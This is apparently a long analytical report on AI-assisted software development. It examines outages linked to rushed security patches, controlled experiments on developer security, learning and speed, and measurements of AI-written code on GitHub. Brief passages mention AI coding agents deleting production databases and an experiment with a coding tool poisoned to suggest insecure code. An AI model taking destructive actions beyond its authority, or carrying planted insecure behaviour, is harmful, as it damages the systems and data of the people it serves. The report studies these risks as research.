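The installation does resemble incompetent use of AI in one respect, because someone went ahead with a change to a live system while it was behaving in a way they did not understand, despite the warning of a failed attempt three weeks earlier. L3Harris had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control, which may be why continuing seemed reasonable. People have long made this kind of mistake without AI. The FAA had a smaller outage in 2009, when a technician from Harris, one of the companies that became L3Harris, misconfigured a router.

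### The evidence for rushed patches

The patching explanation is strongest for the NSA. The developers of PHP, a very common programming language, had patched a vulnerability in it. Clayton said in a television interview that the patching that followed had caused some systems "to not come back up" (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* attributes the same explanation to several other sources.

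The NSA described a "temporary degradation" during scheduled maintenance. This fits Clayton's account, since patching is a form of maintenance, but "scheduled" suggests less panic than some of the press coverage did. Matishak's *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (2026) reports that a source confirmed the PHP explanation, but that nobody yet knew whether the flaw was "AI-derived or human-driven".

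The broader claim, that attempts to fix flaws found by AI had caused that week's outages, comes from The Washington Sun. It cited three people familiar with private talks, who said that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress this. According to Stanciuc, the sources said the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed the systems. A congressional official told the newspaper that organizations were trying to apply many patches at once.

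Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made a similar argument on 17 November, though he called it preliminary. His spokesperson was more specific in *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), linking badly implemented patches to both the NSA outage and the "banking outages".

These reports could all come from the same few briefings, so they may not independently confirm each other. The Sun's sources described what Congress had heard, and Warner's office is part of Congress. The people who gave the briefings also had a reason to prefer this explanation, because a bank sounds more responsible if it broke its website while protecting customers than if it had a bug.

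The only cause JPMorgan Chase has publicly given is "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system", meaning a system on the bank's own premises rather than in the cloud. Slashdot's *JPMorgan Chase Glitch Disrupts Online Banking Across Major US Banks* (2026) quotes the statement. It does not contradict the Sun, because a hurried patch could have introduced the bug. But many software bugs have causes other than security patches, and the bank appears to have published nothing more detailed since.

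The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites an anonymous source at a major bank who said the bank was rushing to deal with a wave of recent patches. It also quotes several security experts who consider patching a likely cause. They know how patches fail in general, but none is reported to have examined the systems that failed. Several also work for or invest in companies that would benefit from concern about flaws found by AI. Their comments make the explanation plausible but don't show that patching caused the outage at any particular bank.

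### What officials meant by "not related"

Trump administration officials denied that the outages were connected. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said there was "zero evidence" of a link and that each outage had its own technical cause. Clayton told a House committee on 18 November that nothing so far indicated the outages were related. Officials also said the NSA's trouble had no connection to the failures at Microsoft, the airlines or the banks.

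These denials contradict the patching explanation less than they seem to. Officials were mostly responding to fears of a coordinated attack. Two organizations can each break their own system with a different patch in the same week, and those outages would be technically unrelated even if the same large number of newly found flaws had put both organizations under pressure. Rubio said companies' patching was at times "creating short-term disruption". Homeland security and intelligence leaders at the same committee hearing tied the disruptions to routine maintenance and patching, according to *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

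The later findings are stronger evidence against the idea that patching explains the whole week. Microsoft's report and Bedford's testimony give detailed causes for the email and flight outages, and neither describes a hurried security fix. Patching is still a well-supported explanation for what happened at the NSA and a possible one for the banks. It may or may not explain what happened at Apple.

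### How patch volume defeats testing

The pressure to rush patches is real, even if rushed patches caused only one of the five outages. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, which the security firm Qualys put at nearly 20 times the November 2025 figure. That multiple is high partly because November 2025 was unusually quiet. In October 2026 Microsoft fixed a record of about 1,400, roughly eight times the 170 or so it fixed in October 2025. Either increase is far more than a testing team could absorb by working a bit harder.

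Testing is more likely to miss a harmful fix when there are many fixes, partly because each one adds another chance of failure. Suppose that each fix has one chance in a thousand of breaking something important, a number chosen only for illustration, and that the fixes fail independently. The chance that at least one of *n* fixes breaks something is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is 6% for 60 fixes, about what Microsoft's total must have been in November 2025, and 70% for 1,200 fixes.

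Two fixes that are harmless separately can also cause problems when installed together. Sixty fixes can form 1,770 pairs, while 1,200 can form 719,400, and nobody tests them all. No customer uses every Microsoft product, and Microsoft combines many fixes into one update, so a bank has far fewer than 1,200 updates to install. But if a combined update breaks an old application, the bank may have to choose between keeping the update and removing it, which would remove the good fixes too.

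Yuval Itzchakov, who co-founded the security company A Security, told Reuters that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. AWS's ordinary rollout, by comparison, takes four or five business days after testing ends. Itzchakov also said that these patches change components that everything else depends on, such as the kernel (the core of an operating system) or a runtime (the software that runs programs written in a particular language). A fix to PHP, for example, can break every PHP program in the organization, not just one website.

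Installing such a patch often means restarting the system, which is itself risky if the system is old and nobody has restarted it for a long time. Recovery can also be slow. At the NSA, logging in put more load on the network than anything else employees did, so managers staggered their arrivals for days to stop them all signing in at once.

Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted about 100,000 CVEs disclosed in 2026, of which 1,363, or about one in 73, were known to have been exploited. Most of the rush to patch may therefore have been unnecessary. Hurrying only the patches that matter would save time, but the 1,363 are known only in hindsight, and some attacks go unnoticed. To guess which new flaw attackers will use, a defender has to know where the flawed component runs and whether an outsider can reach it. In an old bank or agency, perhaps nobody is sure of either.

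According to Forlini, who cites CNBC, Bank of America dealt with the volume by hiring 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff, patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. More people can install more fixes and, if the bank asks them to, run more tests. But new contractors are unlikely to know which forgotten payment program depends on the component they are changing.

### A failure of implementation or a necessary disruption

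Waiting a week to test a patch makes sense if the outages that testing would prevent would do more harm than the break-ins that might happen that week. AI has increased both risks by multiplying the number of patches, each of which may break something, and by helping attackers exploit unpatched holes faster. On the day of the flight halt, the FBI warned that criminals and state-aligned hackers had been automating attacks since August with ARTEX, an AI-powered security testing tool. Some had gained privileged access in under three hours.

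Amit Shah, the chief executive of InstaLILY AI, calls the outages "a failure of implementation". He told Forlini that an AI tool finds a vulnerability in seconds but may not identify what else breaks when someone fixes it, and that the person who approves the patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". Jeff Collins, who runs the technology company WanAware, blames a rush to eliminate every vulnerability out of anxiety about "the theoretical risk of a breach".

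Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance rejects that description. He agrees that staff do not always have time to test every update fully, but sees this as a phase organizations have to go through. He expects the number of newly found flaws to peak and then fall as developers fix the underlying problems. He compares patching to repairing a crack in a bridge, where closing the road is disruptive but a collapse would be worse.

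Shah and Steinhauer largely agree about what happens but disagree about whether anyone had a better option. Steinhauer's bridge comparison justifies planned interruptions better than surprise ones, because a highway department chooses when to close a bridge and puts up signs first. The comparison fits a bank that announces it will close its website on Sunday night better than it fits an agency whose network unexpectedly fails to come back after maintenance.

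He is still right that an outage can be the lesser harm. The NSA told most of its employees to stay at home or come in late, but sources said its classified national security work continued. An intruder in the same network could have done far more damage, perhaps without anyone noticing. If the PHP vulnerability was serious and attackers could reach it, patching quickly may have been the right decision even though it went badly. Outsiders cannot judge this without details of the flaw.

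### Whether any outage was incompetent use

Based on the published evidence, none of the five outages meets the definition. Microsoft and the FAA have given causes that do not involve an AI tool's output or action, and Apple has not given a cause. The NSA and bank outages come closer to meeting the definition.

If the Sun's sources are right about the banks, and AI also found the PHP flaw, then people relied on AI findings that some code was vulnerable, and those findings were apparently correct. They failed to check the patch, which a software supplier normally writes. Installing patches without enough testing caused outages long before AI. The AI tools would have helped to create the pressure, but that doesn't mean people misjudged the tools' findings.

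Slashdot's headline for the Sun's report, *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026), blurs this distinction. "AI-driven patches" could easily mean patches that AI wrote, but the report's opening sentence describes attempts to fix vulnerabilities that AI had identified.

The verdict would change if an AI tool wrote or recommended the particular fix and someone who could not judge its effects approved it, as in Shah's description. It would also change if a tool exaggerated how urgent a flaw was and staff skipped their tests because they trusted its rating. Forlini raises both possibilities, but nobody has published evidence of either in these outages. JPMorgan Chase could probably settle its own case by disclosing what it changed on its systems before 16 November, and why.

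## Experiments on what people notice and learn when AI writes the code

Most of the cases leave open how much more likely the AI tool made the failure, because nobody can see what would have happened without it. Experiments provide some evidence by comparing similar people doing the same task with and without an AI tool. Most of these experiments are small, though, and their results disagree more than their titles suggest.

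### Two early security experiments

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours for five short programming tasks, each with a security risk. Thirty-three could query Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web.

| Task | Secure answers with Codex | Secure answers without it |
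|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

In the folder task, one participant asked Codex for a function that opens a file, then added that it must not open anything outside the folder `/safedir`. Codex produced code that checks whether the file's path starts with `/safedir`. The path `/safedir/../secrets` passes this check, but the two dots mean "go up one level", so the computer opens `/secrets`. A safe function works out where the path leads before checking it. The participant accepted the unsafe function, which passes the obvious test, as Ben's profile page did in the sports club example.

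On every task, people with Codex rated their answers more secure, on average, than people without it rated theirs. Those who trusted Codex most were also more likely to give insecure answers. One participant, who was very weak at JavaScript, explained, "I trusted the machine to know more than I did."

The main weakness is that only 14 people worked without Codex, so each counts for seven percentage points. The 21% of them who signed a message securely were three people. When the researchers pooled the tasks and adjusted for differences in background, the odds of a secure answer were roughly half as high with Codex, but the p-value was 0.056. If Codex had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just over the customary limit of 5%. No single task met the stricter limit that the researchers set for testing several at once. The harm was probably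 real for these users and this tool, but its size is very uncertain.

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found that AI suggestions added little security risk. In the study, 58 students had two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C. As they typed, half the students saw short suggestions from a weaker Codex model that they could accept or ignore. Three researchers then read all the code for security weaknesses.

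The researchers used a test that drug trials use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than the old one. They tested whether severe bugs per line of code were at most 10% more common with Codex. The results supported this for functions that compiled, meaning the computer could turn them into a runnable program (p = 0.04), and were borderline for functions that also passed basic tests (p = 0.06).

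The students with Codex got more of the program to compile, which the rate per line does not show. Their 204 compiling functions contained 451 severe weaknesses, while the other group's 139 contained 290. The rate per function was almost the same, so Codex did not make the students noticeably more careless, but it helped them produce more code of the poor quality that is usual for student C code.

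### Why the two experiments could differ

The tools probably account for part of the difference. Perry's participants could ask for a whole function and paste it in, while Sandoval's saw a few lines at a time and wrote about 60% of their code by hand. That handwritten code contained 63% of their bugs. The two teams also used different measures. One mistake made an answer insecure in Perry's experiment, but only slightly raised the number of bugs per line in Sandoval's.

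The best clue is Perry's C task, because it used the same participants and the same model as the other four. Codex did no clear harm on that task. The usual mistakes in C come from careless memory handling, and people make many of them without AI. Each of the other tasks had a specific trap that a programmer needed to know about. Perry and colleagues noticed that participants who handled the folder task securely had either known about the trap or discovered it while searching the web, and they suspect that participants with Codex searched less. If so, the harm came partly from missing information that a web search could have provided.

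### Newer experiments with working developers

Two experiments published in 2026 recruited mostly working developers. AI companies have since released much stronger models than the ones tested. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) hired 159 people through the freelancing site Upwork to build a small web application with registration, login and a list of links. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third the paid version. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security, then gave each working program one point for each of five common flaws it avoided.

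The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences favoured Gemini but were not statistically significant. Without AI, 40% of the programs stored passwords insecurely, compared with about 19% with Gemini. Nearly all the programs in every group were open to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor did not intend. Perhaps Gemini helped with passwords because safe storage is a standard part of building a login page, while somebody has to think of adding protection against forged requests.

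Jost's team had calculated that it needed 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect, but only 138 submitted working programs, so the study could easily have missed a smaller one. The participants worked remotely, and the researchers could not see what they asked Gemini or verify that the group without AI had not used it.

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) recorded the screens of 44 professional freelancers as they worked on two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and one without AI. The tasks were to open an encrypted connection to a server and to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox with the user's permission.

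Everyone completed the connection task. On the Gmail task, 20 of the 22 people with Copilot produced a working program, in 23 minutes on average. Only 10 of the 22 without it did, and they averaged 62 minutes. No program in either group was fully secure, although participants had been told that the researchers would evaluate security.

On the connection task, none of the 44 participants included a check of the name on the server's certificate. A server proves its identity with a certificate, and the program has to check both that the certificate is genuine and that it names the server the program meant to reach. Without the name check, an attacker with a genuine certificate for another site can impersonate the server and read the traffic. The program connects just as well without this check, so running the program does not reveal the problem.

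Since nobody wrote a secure program, the experiment could not show whether Copilot changed the share of secure programs. The researchers could compare only individual mistakes, which were about equally common with and without Copilot. But Copilot doubled the number of working but insecure Gmail programs from 10 to 20, and only a working program can expose someone's inbox. As with Sandoval's students, an AI tool can increase the amount of insecure software that people put to use without changing the rate of mistakes. This may be part of what happened with the open Supabase databases.

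### Asking the assistant about security

Only two of Mousavi's 44 participants deliberately raised security with Copilot. One asked for a security review of a working program, received sensible recommendations and finished without acting on them. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert, but it still wrote code that trusted any certificate. Copilot fixed that flaw when the participant asked it to double-check.

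The researchers later added a single request for a security review to the end of 38 saved conversations. On the connection task, Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption standard but added only 42% of the missing name checks. It often mentioned the name check without adding it. On the Gmail task, it recommended storing passwords and tokens more safely but never mentioned several other missing protections.

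Asking the AI assistant about security is therefore worth the few seconds it takes. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), for which researchers interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them code, reports that AI assistants produce plausible code with incomplete security unless developers explicitly direct them otherwise. The person still needs some knowledge to judge the reply. Newer models may do more without being asked, but these experiments cannot show how much more.

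### Automation bias or ordinary overconfidence

People who submit flawed AI code might have made the same mistake just as confidently without AI, so the flaw alone does not show automation bias. Most of Mousavi's participants failed to recognise that their code was insecure, whether or not they had used Copilot. On the Gmail task, five people without Copilot and two with it said their solution was insecure. The difference was in the same direction as Perry's result on confidence, but it was not statistically significant.

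An experiment by Oh and others, summarised by Jost and colleagues, gives more direct evidence. In it, 30 professionals wrote code, some of them with a tool that had been poisoned to suggest insecure code. The people with the poisoned tool were more likely to write insecure code. They had the skill to avoid at least some of these mistakes, since similar people without the tool avoided them.

In Perry's database task, 36% of participants with Codex wrote code open to SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a form and the program runs it. Without Codex, 7% did. The code Codex suggested often put the visitor's text straight into the command. Participants with no security experience copied 25% of its outputs on this task, compared with 7% for those who had some.

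Those copying rates also show that people rejected most of what Codex offered. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study by Sabouri and others in which developers ultimately kept only 52% of an AI tool's suggestions. But programmers may reject a suggestion because it does not run or does not suit the program, and rejecting code for those reasons does not protect them from code that works but is insecure.

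There is less evidence about people who review code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews of the code they were checking. The reviews shifted the experts' attention and led them to find more minor problems, but the number of serious problems they found did not increase. The reviews also did not save time or make the experts more confident. An automatic review may therefore make a reviewer look more thorough without making a serious failure less likely. The question is far from settled, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of automation bias and fatigue among reviewers of AI-written code.

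### What people learn while the AI writes

Bainbridge worried about skills that people lose or never acquire. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a small part of this concern with 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library that lets a Python program handle several jobs at once. Participants had 35 minutes for two Trio tasks, and half had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on reading Trio code, finding errors and explaining concepts.

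The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Anthropic sells coding tools, so it had little commercial reason to want this result. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference could be due to chance.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors while working, typically three, compared with one for people using AI, and had to fix them on their own. Forgetting the word `await`, for example, produces a warning that a programmer can resolve only by learning how Trio waits for a job to finish. The assistant's code usually ran the first time, so people who used it got less practice fixing errors.

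The average hides large differences between people in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 of them by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
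| Let the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking the assistant to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who asked for explanations or concepts did about as well as the group without AI, and took only a few minutes longer than those who handed the whole task to the assistant. People who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix the code were the slowest and scored the worst. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it did not noticeably help.

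The table is weak evidence for recommending any approach, because the groups are tiny and the participants chose their own. The two people who scored 86% may have been more curious, and might have done well with any method. A better test would randomly assign people to ask for explanations.

The writer Tom Smykowski objects that the trial measures how AI affects learning something new, not programming in general (InfoQ, 2026). He is right, and this limits the result. But people often use AI because something is new to them. The effect also wasn't confined to beginners, since more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and the people without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience.

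The results may also not apply to engineers who will work with a library for years. They may take more trouble to learn it than the participants, who had to finish as fast as possible and had no particular reason to remember Trio. The quiz came straight after an hour-long session, so it didn't measure what anyone knew a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further because agents leave the person even less to do. This is plausible, but the study tested only a chat assistant.

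In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies on their first recruitment platform, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter instructions. Shen and Tamkin then changed platforms and checked the screen recordings. Jost's team excluded seven people who admitted using AI but could not detect anyone who didn't admit it. Hidden AI use in the comparison group is a problem for the whole field because it makes the two groups look more alike than they should. It could have contributed to Jost's lack of a clear difference.

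### How fast developers think they are

Developers can also misjudge how AI affects their speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The trial covered 16 experienced developers and 246 real tasks from open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, and developers who could use it mostly chose the Cursor editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24% and afterwards believed it had shortened them by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

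The developers reported their own task times, so the gap between what they believed and what they recorded is hard to attribute to timing errors by the researchers. METR (2025) later explained that the evidence for this gap is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown, whose margin of error nearly included zero. METR also thought the gap was more likely than the slowdown to appear in other settings.

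The slowdown finding is probably out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both margins of error included no change. The true benefit could be much larger, because the experiment missed some of the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most. METR calls the new data an unreliable signal.

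The second experiment does not show whether developers still misjudge the effect by as much, but METR warns that their estimates of their own speed can be quite unreliable. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) found that technical workers typically reported working three times as fast with AI, but it gave reasons to doubt answers that large. METR's own staff reported a smaller increase in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

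The developers in the 2025 trial knew their projects very well and had recorded their times, yet they still misjudged whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. That mistake does not cause an outage, and their code went through strict review before anyone used it, but it shows that feeling that work with an AI tool is going well is poor evidence that it is. Developers usually have even less evidence about whether their code is secure, because nobody records flaws they failed to notice.

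### Whether other people can maintain the code

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) found no evidence for the common fear that AI-assisted code is hard for the next developer to work with. Their experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, new participants were randomly assigned the resulting programs and extended them without AI.

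The new developers took about as long with AI-assisted code as with other code, and the quality of their work did not differ significantly. The researchers measured quality partly with CodeHealth, an automatic score from CodeScene, the company where Borg works. Their analysis suggests that any benefit from AI was small and very uncertain. The results are good evidence against the fear that AI-assisted code is harder for others to maintain when competent developers use an assistant on a task of this size.

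The experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Users have a fair chance to tidy up after an assistant that completes a few functions, but may not after an agent that changes thirty files. The researchers recommend studying whether AI leads to bloated programs, and whether developers build up "cognitive debt" by leaving more of the thinking to the tool.

The experiment also did not measure how well authors understood their own code, because everyone in the second phase was new to the code. Shen and Tamkin found a loss in that understanding. Both results can be true, since code can be readable even when its author cannot explain it. Usually a colleague can read the code instead, but during an outage at night the team may need an answer from the author within minutes.

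### Beginners and experts

Everyone in these experiments could already program at least a little. Perry's team screened people with a question about a simple loop, and Mousavi's required a year of Java. None included anyone like Lemkin, who built an application on Replit without a developer. Such an experiment would be awkward to run because most people who cannot program would hand in nothing without AI, leaving no code to compare. The Gmail task came closest to this problem, since 12 of the 22 people without Copilot did not get a fully working program.

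Expertise did not reliably lead to secure code. In Jost's experiment, more experienced programmers wrote somewhat more secure code, but the link was weak, and the paper gives two different figures for its strength. Participants with security experience did no better than those without it. None of Mousavi's participants produced a secure program, whatever their background. Perry's participants did better if they had taken a security class, though the result barely reached statistical significance.

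Knowing about the particular pitfall, such as the two dots in a path or the name on a certificate, seems to be what protects people. A developer with ten years of experience may not know about it. This agrees with the survey by Latif and colleagues, in which developers' understanding of a piece of code did not depend on seniority.

### What a short task cannot show about a live system

The participants nearly always started from a known state, with a fresh file or a small program that the researchers had prepared. None of these experiments put people in Grigorev's position, working on a system that had changed while he was looking elsewhere. Most also used tools that suggested code and left the person to run it, so they provide little evidence about agents that hold credentials and act within seconds.

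Small experiments are also bad at detecting rare disasters. Suppose a trial has 246 tasks, as many as METR's, and no databases are deleted. The highest failure rate *p* still reasonably compatible with this result satisfies (1 − *p*)²⁴⁶ = 0.05, so *p* is about 1.2%. The trial could not rule out one deletion in about 80 tasks, a rate that would be unacceptable to a company whose engineers run thousands of agent tasks a week.

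Experiments can make people look better or worse than they are at work. Participants are fresh, know that someone will examine their code, and in several experiments were explicitly told to think about security. An engineer with approval fatigue has none of these advantages. But participants usually work alone, while a good company has colleagues, tests and a staging system to catch some mistakes.

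Researchers could get closer to real conditions without risking anyone's data by giving engineers a practice copy of a cloud system for several weeks, along with an agent that is nearly always right but rarely proposes a destructive command. The share of engineers who approve the destructive command, and how that share changes over time, would measure the danger more directly than a quiz.

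## How common these failures are in deployed software

Researchers can get far more data from deployed software than from experiments, including millions of public code changes and tens of thousands of security advisories. But nobody randomly assigned the developers to work with or without AI, and researchers often cannot tell which code an AI tool wrote.

### Why famous incidents give no rate

We can't tell from the famous incidents how often AI-assisted changes fail, because we would need to know both how many changes failed and how many were made in total.

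Companies seldom publish the causes of their failures. Meta's exposure became public because The Information obtained internal messages, and Grigorev's lost database became known because he wrote about it. Failures involving AI also attract more attention. Crane's post about PocketOS drew millions of views, and a developer who had deleted the same database by hand would probably have had a much smaller audience. There are therefore more failures than the public record shows, and AI's share of all failures is probably smaller than its share of the reported ones.

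The number of AI-assisted changes is just as hard to establish. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites an estimate that 28.66% of the repositories on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, used coding agents by February 2026. A repository holds a project's code and its commits, or recorded changes. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched a collection of more than 180 million repositories and found AI-attributed commits from December 2025 to April 2026 in 315,426 projects, or fewer than one in 500. Their collection presumably includes many copies and abandoned projects, which could explain much of the gap. Even in the projects with AI-attributed commits, AI's share of commits was only 6.7% in March 2026, up from 1.6% in December.

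These counts depend heavily on which traces researchers look for. Some agents commit code from their own account, some add a line to the commit message, and others leave almost no trace. In one snapshot, Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 commits from Claude Code's own account, and 850,157 when they also searched commit messages. Searching by account, as most adoption studies do, therefore found only 3.3% of the commits they could detect, and nobody knows how many others left no trace.

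Other researchers count pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change into a project. In one such dataset, OpenAI's Codex had 814,522 pull requests, but Khosravani and Mockus could find only 843 of its commits, because the usual way of merging its work removes its name.

### Shares of incidents and shares of changes

To judge whether AI makes incidents more likely, AI's share of a company's incidents has to be compared with its share of the changes. Suppose a company made 1,000 changes in six months, 600 of them with AI, and 20 of the 1,000 caused an incident. If 12 of those 20 changes were made with AI, then AI was involved in 60% of the incidents, but changes made with and without AI caused incidents at the same 2% rate.

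| AI's share of incidents | Incidents from the 600 AI-assisted changes | Incidents from the other 400 | Risk per AI-assisted change | Risk per other change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 8 | 2% | 2% |
| 75% | 15 | 5 | 2.5% | 1.25% |

If AI assists 60% of changes, those changes are as risky as the others when they account for 60% of incidents, and twice as risky when they account for 75%. If *c* is AI's share of changes and *i* its share of incidents, the relative risk is [*i* / (1 − *i*)] ÷ [*c* / (1 − *c*)]. If AI assisted only 10% of changes, a 30% share of incidents would mean nearly four times the risk.

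Amazon's statement that only one of its March outages involved AI tools does not include the share of changes that AI assisted. If the statement covered the four high-severity incidents of that week, AI was involved in 25% of them. That would be reassuring if AI had assisted most of the week's changes, but worrying if it had assisted a tenth of them. Even with that information, four incidents are too few for a reliable rate.

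AI can lead to more incidents without making each change riskier, because it lets people make more changes. If a company used to make 400 changes in six months and AI lets it make 1,000, a steady risk of 2% per change takes it from 8 incidents to 20. Its engineers would be right that things break more often since AI arrived, even though its AI supplier could correctly say that AI-assisted changes are no worse than others.

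Unmarked AI code also distorts the comparison. Suppose AI-assisted changes are twice as risky, as in the second row, but a researcher recognises only 20 of the 600. Those 20 fail at a rate of 2.5%. The researcher takes the other 980 changes for human work, and they fail at a rate of about 2% because 580 of them are AI-assisted. The researcher would therefore conclude that AI-assisted changes are only about 25% riskier than human ones.

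### Files that credit an AI tool

The simplest way to find AI-generated code is to look for developers who say they used AI. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) searched GitHub for comments that credited one of four AI tools, such as "by ChatGPT". The study collected 7,703 files in three popular languages and dropped 586 in which the phrase was not in a comment. It then ran CodeQL, a static analysis tool that looks for known risky patterns in code without running it. CodeQL found no weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) list in 87.9% of the remaining 7,117 files.

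This figure is for individual files, and a program usually has many. If each file independently had a 12.1% chance of a weakness, a program of 20 files would have a 92% chance of at least one. Weaknesses probably cluster in certain projects, so the true figure would be lower, but a large majority of programs could still have a weakness even if 87.9% of files have none.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that Schreiber and Tippe did not compare the AI files with human code written for the same purpose, and that direct security comparisons of this kind remain narrow. Without that comparison, their result cannot show whether ChatGPT made these files safer or more dangerous than they would otherwise have been.

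The sample is also old and unusual. The searches date from February 2024, before coding agents were common, and over 90% of the files came from ChatGPT. Schreiber and Tippe suspect that people who credit an AI tool in a comment are more often students or beginners. The researchers treated everything below the comment as AI code, but the first weakness was typically 43 lines below it, in code a person may have written.

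CodeQL can overcount or undercount security weaknesses. Schreiber and Tippe included its checks for code quality, so some of the weaknesses they counted, such as failing to close a file after use, may be of little value to an attacker. But static analysis misses flaws in a program's logic, and it would also miss an open Supabase table if the access rules were stored only in the database.

### A classifier with many false alarms

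In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a classifier to label code as written by a person or an AI based on the code itself, so they did not have to rely on developers disclosing their use of AI. They ran it on changes to GitHub's 1,000 most popular projects from 2022 to mid-2025, and on more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. They used the code it labelled human as their baseline.

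The classifier makes too many mistakes to show how much code in each language is AI-written. In a test on equal amounts of human and AI code, it caught 72.2% of the AI files, and 71.6% of the files it labelled AI were AI-written. It therefore mislabelled about 29% of the human files as AI, so a project with no AI code would appear to be about 29% AI. Wang and colleagues report AI shares of 25% for Java, 27% for C and around 33% for JavaScript and PHP, most or all of which could be false positives. Only the shares for TypeScript and C#, at about 45%, are clearly above what errors alone would produce.

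The human files in the test dated from 2008 to 2010, so the error rate on recent code could be lower or higher. Wang and colleagues put AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. This suggests that the error rate on recent code is not much lower.

The paper's findings about where AI code concentrates are less clear than its abstract suggests. The abstract lists tests among the places where AI code is common and says that core logic remains mostly human, but in the detailed results the AI share is 39% for documentation, 34% for core logic, 22% for tests and 10% for configuration files. The high share for documentation makes sense, since awkward wording there does not crash software.

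Two categories of weakness had unusually high AI shares. The share was 50.7% for CWE-1236, in which a program exports text that a spreadsheet will run as a formula, and 43.1% for CWE-916, weak protection of stored passwords. Both are well above 29%, so AI tools may be prone to these weaknesses. But the classifier might also label this kind of routine code as AI-written even when a person wrote it.

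Wang and colleagues also say that shared AI models spread near-identical insecure templates across unrelated projects. This is plausible, because millions of people put similar questions to a few models. But counts of weakness categories are weak evidence for it, since two projects can have the same category of flaw without sharing any code. Wang and colleagues found no clear difference in severity between AI and human vulnerabilities, with median scores of 7.00 and 7.10 out of 10, but with so many wrong labels, they could easily have missed a difference.

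### Comparisons with human changes

Recorded coding sessions identify AI code more reliably than comments or classifiers do. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had installed a tool that logs whether the agent or the person wrote each line. They ran Semgrep, another static analysis tool, on each project before and after a commit and counted the new security findings.

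Commits in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the code had 0.47 new security findings per 1,000 lines, almost four times the rate of 0.12 when a person wrote everything. When the agent and the person shared the writing, the rate was 0.15. This is the most direct evidence from real projects that code written almost entirely by agents has more security flaws.

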